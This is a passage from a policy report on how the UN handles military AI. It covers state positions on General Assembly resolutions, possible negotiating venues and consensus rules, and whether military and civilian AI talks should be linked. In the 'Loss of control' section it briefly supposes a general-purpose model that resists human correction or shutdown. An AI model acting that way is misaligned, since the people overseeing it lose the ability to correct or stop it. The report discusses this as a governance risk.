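This argument is weak legally, because neither the Assembly's resolutions on weapons nor an informal meeting binds states, but it makes more sense politically. If the Assembly keeps adopting texts on responsible use, other governments may come to treat them as the normal standard and criticise the United States for falling short of rules it voted against. The sponsors mainly reply that they have not decided in advance where the process should lead. That may reassure undecided governments, but it does not answer a government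 that objects to the UN discussing the subject at all.

The United States still takes part in some UN work on the subject. UNIDIR opened a centre on AI, peace and security in June 2026, and its director, Robin Geiss, said that all five major nuclear powers had helped to fund it, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). The centre launched a forum on military AI in October. Washington may find this work easier to accept because a research institute can bring experts together without asking governments to vote.

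### Objections from Russia, Iran and Belarus

Russia objects to the content of the resolutions as well as the process. In November 2025 it told the First Committee that the sponsors were promoting an "exclusively Western approach" based on responsible use, according to an automatic transcript from UN Transcripts. It complained that terms such as "human-centred" and "trustworthy" do not come from humanitarian law. This criticism of the vocabulary is fair, since the terms have no settled legal meaning, but the 2024 resolution uses them alongside compliance with international law and does not replace legal duties with them.

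Russia also accused the sponsors of exaggerating the risks, and argued that AI can make weapons more effective and reduce errors. The Netherlands, one of the sponsors, told the committee that AI can protect civilians and prevent wars in the right hands but do the opposite in the wrong ones (Kingdom of the Netherlands, *UNGA 1C80*).

Some of Russia's criticism was practical. The draft did not explain how the Geneva discussion would be organised, and Russia warned that delegations might repeat familiar positions, as it said they had at UN consultations on autonomous weapons in New York in May 2025. The June meeting partly confirmed this warning. It ended without agreement on any substantive measure, though it showed how many states wanted a permanent process.

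In Geneva, Russia said it could accept a multilateral dialogue on military AI that was inclusive, worked by consensus and involved all the major powers. It called REAIM "destructive" and accused a narrow group of countries of using it to impose ready-made solutions on everyone else. Russia's exclusion from the summits gives this complaint some force. The complaint is less convincing about the UN process, in which Russia has submitted its views, attended the meeting and voted on every text. According to Just Security, the sponsors would probably argue that the summits complement a universal process because they bring in companies and other participants.

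Iran said it was too early to claim that international law applies fully to AI, and that a few countries must not monopolise the technology. Belarus complained that the draft did not define its key concepts, and it wanted discussion of the subject to stay in existing bodies. Both countries abstained on the resolution as a whole.

### China's support and its limits

China has backed the Assembly's work on military AI. It voted for resolution 80/58, attended the exchanges and supported a new UN process. At the meeting, it also accused the United States, which did not attend, of supervising its AI companies too weakly.

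China gives up little by offering this support while the process produces only discussion. Just Security expects China to be cautious about anything that would limit its military advantages, and its voting record is consistent with that. On the day it voted for resolution 80/58, China abstained on a separate resolution on autonomous weapons, in which the Assembly urged the CCW's parties to complete their work "with a view to future negotiations". China abstained even though it says publicly that it favours a binding instrument on such weapons.

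### Where the talks could continue

States have discussed three main options besides the structured dialogue.

| Venue | Who takes part in decisions | Decision rule | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new open-ended working group | Any of the 193 UN member states | Majority or consensus, depending on its mandate | The Assembly would first have to create it |
| UN Disarmament Commission | All 193 UN member states | Consensus | US opposition stopped formal work there in 2026 |
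| CCW expert group | The convention's 128 parties | Consensus | Its mandate covers only autonomous weapons |

Russia prefers the Disarmament Commission because it includes every state and has experience in drafting recommendations. This preference seems genuine, although Just Security suggests that the proposal may have been mischievous, since US opposition had already limited the commission to informal talks about its working methods. Russia had made the same suggestion in November 2025, before that dispute, arguing that the commission could discuss military AI at no extra cost. But the commission will be of little use while the United States blocks the topic.

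The case for waiting for the CCW has also weakened, because the expert group's new mandate still leaves out decision-support systems. But a new group would add to the work of governments, which have recently had to staff UN working groups on biological weapons, cyber security and outer space. Small delegations struggle to follow them all, and would find a working group on a few specific topics easier to manage than one on every military use of AI.

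### What consensus would gain and cost

Just Security suggests that a consensus rule could make Russia and the United States more willing to take part, because either could block an outcome it disliked. Voluntary norms both had accepted would also carry more weight than norms they had voted against.

Cyber security offers a precedent. A UN open-ended working group on the subject adopted its final report unanimously in 2025, and a permanent body that also works by consensus is taking over from it. Belarus praised the outcome as proof that countries can still find common ground, but Iran told the First Committee that after 25 years of talks, states still disagreed about how international law applies to cyberspace.

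The votes on resolution 80/58 give a sense of what a strict consensus rule could have blocked. Delegations asked the First Committee to vote separately on 15 paragraphs, and at least one state opposed seven of the first ten. The paragraph affirming that international law applies to military AI passed by 144 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. Under a consensus rule, that single objection could have removed it. Russia also said it would vote against the paragraphs that set up the Geneva meeting, so under the same rule the exchanges there might never have taken place.

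A consensus rule also seems unlikely to bring the United States back. In the Disarmament Commission, it could have blocked any recommendation on emerging technologies, yet it refused to let the commission put the subject on its agenda. Russia came to Geneva without a guarantee of consensus. The sponsors could therefore give up majority rule and gain little participation, at least under the current US administration.

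A working group under the Assembly could seek consensus on its recommendations. If one or two states blocked them, the sponsors could still put the same ideas to the Assembly in a new resolution and pass it by majority, an option the CCW lacks.

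## Should military AI stay separate from the UN's civilian AI talks?

The UN discusses civilian and military AI in separate talks, each of which excludes the other's subject. Military questions need specialists and more time than the civilian talks could give them, which is a good reason to keep the talks separate. But the same companies now sell AI models to both civilian customers and armed forces, and no UN forum tracks a model across both uses. Links between the talks could partly address this without merging them.

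The dispute is about whether military AI should share a forum with civilian AI. Military AI can be kept out of the civilian talks and still be discussed at the UN. REAIM's sponsors also work through the General Assembly, and Just Security expects them to defend the summits as a complement to a universal process there.

### The civilian track

In 2024 UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that promised a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI. The General Assembly created both without a vote on 26 August 2025, through resolution 79/325, according to UN records.

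The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the two bodies modest powers, and neither negotiates binding rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They summarise existing research in an annual report, which should be useful to governments without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days where governments, companies and others compare experience.

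The preamble states that the resolution and the activities of both bodies are "limited to the non-military domain" and "do not refer to artificial intelligence ...".

Negotiators tightened this limit over the summer of 2025. In the second revised draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the word "non-military" described only the Global Digital Compact. The next draft applied it to the resolution, and a draft of 17 July extended it to everything the Panel and the Dialogue do. Under the earlier wording, the Panel could perhaps have written a short paper on AI in targeting and called it part of its work on AI's risks, but the final wording rules that out.

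The Assembly appointed the Panel's members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. According to AP (2026), the UN had chosen the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, and the US delegate complained that the selection was not transparent. The delegate also called the Panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and urged the organisation to return to its "core missions" (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). The first mission the delegate listed was international peace and security. Military AI falls under that mission, yet the United States had voted against resolution 80/58 about ten weeks earlier. Moving military AI from one track to the other is therefore unlikely to gain US support.

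### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. After the Panel presented its first annual report, participants discussed four themes, which eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists as the opportunities and wider effects of AI, unequal access to it, safety, and human rights.

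El Salvador and Estonia chaired the meeting and published a summary of where views were converging. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four points: AI could do much for development if countries build the capacity to use it well; gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine who benefits; human rights, and children's safety in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life; and no government or company can govern AI alone.

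None of these points concerns military AI, and published accounts of the meeting don't mention any government asking to add it. UN officials had already told journalists that military uses fell outside the Dialogue's mandate, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. The clearest calls to connect civilian and military AI had come three weeks earlier, from rights groups at the informal exchanges on military AI.

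### The case for separate talks

The civilian talks have little room for military questions. The Dialogue must fit safety, human rights, infrastructure, open-source software and several other subjects into two days a year. The June exchanges on military AI took three days and thirteen sessions but left only one hour for proposed norms, according to *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* by Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta.

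Military AI talks also need different specialists from civilian ones. A delegate needs to know humanitarian law and something about military operations to judge whether a commander took enough care before approving a strike. Bruun and colleagues suggest that states chose Geneva for the June exchanges partly because a decade of talks on autonomous weapons had built up that knowledge there. The Assembly could widen the civilian mandate with one resolution, and a joint forum could invite the same specialists, but it would be rebuilding expertise that Geneva already has.

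Defence ministries may also be more willing to talk in a separate setting, since a ministry that hesitates to show its test results to other armed forces is very unlikely to present them to an audience of 3,000. In *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Afina and Persi Paoli (2025) link the slow progress on military AI to secrecy, distrust, weak political will and a shortage of staff and money.

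But separate talks have not guaranteed attendance. The United States did not attend in June, and according to Joris and colleagues, Israel and most of the large technology companies in the military market took no active part. According to Just Security, Washington has not rejected REAIM in the way it has rejected a UN role in AI governance. If that is right, the United States objects mainly to the UN's involvement, and the point about willing ministries is a better argument for keeping the summits than for a separate UN process.

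Separation might also protect civilian cooperation from security disputes. A country that wants help with computing power or training should not have to wait for the major powers to agree about drones. Recent votes offer a test of whether the civilian track has stayed clear of these disputes.

### Votes on civilian and military AI

In late November 2026 Russia put a draft resolution on the Panel and the Dialogue to the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions. The draft covered only non-military uses of AI. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which took the result from a UN press release of 25 November, *Second Committee Approves 13 Resolutions, amid Divisions over AI Governance, International Trade*. Russia's deputy ambassador,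 Dmitry Chumakov, put the number of abstentions at 42, as did Russian state media such as Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026). The full Assembly is due to vote on the draft in December.

Among the opponents, the United States said that the draft favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, complained that it tried to influence a separate UN digital process before the real discussion had begun, and Canada said its objections were mainly procedural. Chumakov said in the legal news agency RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) that Russia had removed the most disputed passages, but that some states still opposed giving priority to developing countries and expressing concern about the concentration of technology in a few companies and states.

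Leaving military AI out did not keep the civilian track united, as none of the reported objections were about weapons. It did not keep out security disputes either. In February, Ukraine abstained on the Panel's membership because it saw a Russian member's links to Russian state institutions as a conflict of interest. Some governments may also have voted against the November draft because Russia sponsored it, although the reported explanations do not include that reason.

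| Text | Subject | Led by | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 79/325 (August 2025) | Civilian | Costa Rica and Spain | No vote | – | – |
| Resolution 80/58 (December 2025) | Military | Netherlands and South Korea | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| Panel appointments (February 2026) | Civilian | Secretary-General's list | 117 | 2 | 2 |
| Draft on the Panel and the Dialogue (November 2026, committee vote) | Civilian | Russia | 79 | 57 | 47 |

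The sponsor and content of each text explain the votes on resolution 80/58 and the Russian draft better than whether the text covered military or civilian AI. The votes are therefore poor evidence that states agree more about military AI. The Netherlands and South Korea had 66 co-sponsors for resolution 80/58, which asked for a three-day meeting. Russia, at war with a neighbour and at odds with most Western governments, asked states to take positions on technology transfer, digital sovereignty and the UN's central role. A military text can split the Assembly too, as when 44 states abstained on the resolution on nuclear command and control.

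The claim that separation protects the civilian talks is weaker than it first appears, but it still has some force because the Dialogue is young and already divided. A dispute over targeting software would give governments another reason to vote against the Dialogue.

### The case for joining them

Joris and colleagues, who work for the rights groups ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International, object to "military exceptionalism", the practice of treating military AI as separate from civilian AI. Armed forces often use general-purpose models that companies first built for civilian customers. The same companies provide the cloud services, computing power and engineers who maintain the system. Governments are also mixing civilian and military AI. Bruun and colleagues note that the European Union included defence among the 11 priority sectors in its October 2025 strategy for wider use of AI, a departure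 from its usual practice of keeping the two apart.

The rights groups want rules for military AI to start from the rules states have already accepted for civilian AI, with special provisions only where military use requires them. They cite the EU's AI Act, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and resolution 78/265, in which the Assembly called on states in 2024 not to use AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law.

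In all three examples, states accepted the principles but did not apply them to their armed forces. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, the convention excludes national defence, and resolution 78/265 covers only non-military systems. The rights groups object to these exemptions, among other things. Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI* urges states to stop using "defence" or "national security" as a blanket excuse to avoid regulation. A joint UN forum would give Privacy International a larger audience for that demand, but only the EU and the convention's parties can remove their own exemptions.

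#### Human rights

There is more direct evidence for the complaint about human rights. Most of the invited speakers in the official June sessions were specialists in humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, while staff of the UN human rights office spoke at side events. Delegates agreed that human rights law applies to military AI, but according to Joris and colleagues, they mentioned rights such as privacy only in passing.

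This leaves out much of what happens before a strike. An army may build a target list from face scans, phone records and records of a whole population's movements. Humanitarian law has detailed rules on whether it may attack a person on that list. Human rights law also covers whether the army had a legal basis for collecting everyone's data and whether it needed so much. These questions arise in peacetime too, when ministries buy systems and companies train them.

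To meet this objection without merging the talks, governments could invite the human rights office to speak in the official sessions of the new structured dialogue and give data collection its own session. The UN's human rights system has also taken up the subject independently. Afina and Persi Paoli recount that in 2022 the Human Rights Council asked its Advisory Committee to study new military technologies.

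Privacy International's other demands would be much harder to meet in either forum. It wants a moratorium on AI systems for the use of force, including decision-support systems, until international rules and safeguards are in place, and it wants companies to stop supplying such systems in the meantime. Armed forces that already rely on this software would almost certainly refuse, and a joint forum would bring that dispute into the civilian talks.

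#### Loss of control

People in both tracks worry about losing control of AI, but they often mean different things. In his 2025 report on military AI, the Secretary-General was concerned about human control over the use of force, which a hurried officer can lose even when the software works as designed. In the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, loss of control means people can no longer correct a model or shut it down.

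Military and civilian AI concerns overlap when an armed force lets a general-purpose model act on its own, for example by managing a computer network or assigning drones to search areas. A model that resists correction would be dangerous in a bank and more dangerous in a military headquarters. Civilian researchers are likely to publish evidence of such behavior first, because they can test models openly. This seems the strongest argument for connecting the two tracks in some way, although they would need to share evidence more than negotiate together.

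The UN Security Council already discusses military and civilian AI together. Bruun and colleagues report that South Korea convened a council debate in September 2025 on AI and international peace and security, in which members considered misuse and the loss of human control. But the council has only 15 members, and any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution.

### One model, two customers

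Suppose a company sells the same general-purpose language model to a hospital, which uses it to summarise patients' records, and to a defence ministry, which uses it to summarise intelligence reports about buildings that may contain weapons. The model sometimes drops expressions of doubt when it shortens a long document. A doctor at the hospital prescribes the wrong drug because a summary lists a suspected illness as confirmed. At the ministry, an unverified rumour about a rocket store appears in a summary as fact, and an officer approves a strike on a family's home.

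Governments could raise the hospital's problem at the Global Dialogue, under safety or human rights. United Nations in Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* lists healthcare among the areas where rights are central. The Panel's annual report could review the research on faulty summaries.

The ministry's problem belongs in the structured dialogue and at the REAIM summits. If the ministry had endorsed the 2026 summit text, it would have agreed to test the model for this use and record each recommendation. The CCW expert group would be relevant only if the model were part of an autonomous weapon.

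| Part of the problem | Where states can discuss it | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital summaries | Global Dialogue, with evidence from the Panel | Military use of the same model |
| Intelligence summaries | Structured dialogue and REAIM | Failures in civilian use |
| The model as part of an autonomous weapon | CCW expert group | Use by an officer who makes the decision |
| The fault in the model itself | Each forum, for its own uses | A way to pass warnings between them |

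If the hospital finds the fault first, no UN body is responsible for warning defence ministries. The company might warn them, but neither track requires it to. If a ministry finds the fault first, a warning to the hospital is even less likely, because the ministry may classify the incident. The boundary looks stranger still for an army hospital, because the two mandates, read literally, would put its patient-record software in the military talks and the same software in a city hospital in the civilian ones.

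Merging the talks would solve less of this than it seems. Neither forum tests models or issues binding rules, and a combined one would have no inspectors either. The EU's code of practice comes closer, because developers who sign its safety chapter agree to assess certain serious risks in their most advanced models. Bruun and colleagues list these risks as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, which leaves out a model's tendency to drop the word "suspected".

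The ministry would therefore have to protect itself when it buys the model. Arguello's policy brief *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction*, based on remarks at the June exchanges, recommends that states vet suppliers, make sure they can audit a system and agree on how to communicate incidents. It also warns that importing software may create dependency. A contract could require the company to report serious faults found by any of its customers, including hospitals, which would help this ministry more than another item on a UN agenda.

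### Links between separate tracks

The easiest way to link the two sets of talks is for military delegations to use what the Panel writes about AI in general. This needs no new mandate, because Resolution 79/325 stops the Panel from writing about military AI but does not stop delegations from using its other work. A finding that models drop expressions of doubt, for example, is as useful to a defence ministry as to a civilian one. The Panel's co-chairs can also brief the full Assembly up to twice a year, and every government in the military talks has a seat there. The organisers of the structured dialogue could open each meeting with a summary of the Panel's latest report and leave delegates to work out the military consequences.

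Diplomats have carried civilian work into military talks before. In March 2024 Brazil gave the CCW expert group a paper on a standard from the IEEE, an engineers' association, for ethically designed robots, and suggested using the standard to build confidence between states. Afina and Persi Paoli see technical standards as a practical addition to broad principles, since engineers can apply them directly. They also suggest that each country name a body to oversee military AI, much as the AI Act requires EU members to do for civilian AI. A national office that followed both sets of talks could pass warnings between them without any decision at the UN.

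UNIDIR's new centre could hold joint briefings. Just Security describes it as a permanent home for discussion and institutional memory in Geneva, where much of the work on military AI takes place. Giacomo Persi Paoli, who heads UNIDIR's security and technology programme, said at the June exchanges that states should build on existing AI frameworks rather than start from scratch. A Panel member, a military tester and someone from the human rights office might use a briefing to discuss a single fault, such as the one in the example.

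Even small links between the military and civilian talks take staff time. Zambia abstained on the Russian draft because developing countries had no secured funding to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue, which will meet in New York in May 2027. Only 31 states sent the Secretary-General their views on military AI in 2025, compared with 73 for a similar report on autonomous weapons a year earlier. Joint briefings would help smaller delegations most if they replaced existing sessions and were available online.

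The Assembly would have to make a new decision before the Panel itself could study military uses. It could do so in the session that begins in September 2027, when states review the Global Digital Compact and may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms. But a government that objected to the wider subject could then oppose renewing the Panel at all, and if the Panel ended, military delegations would lose research they can already use.
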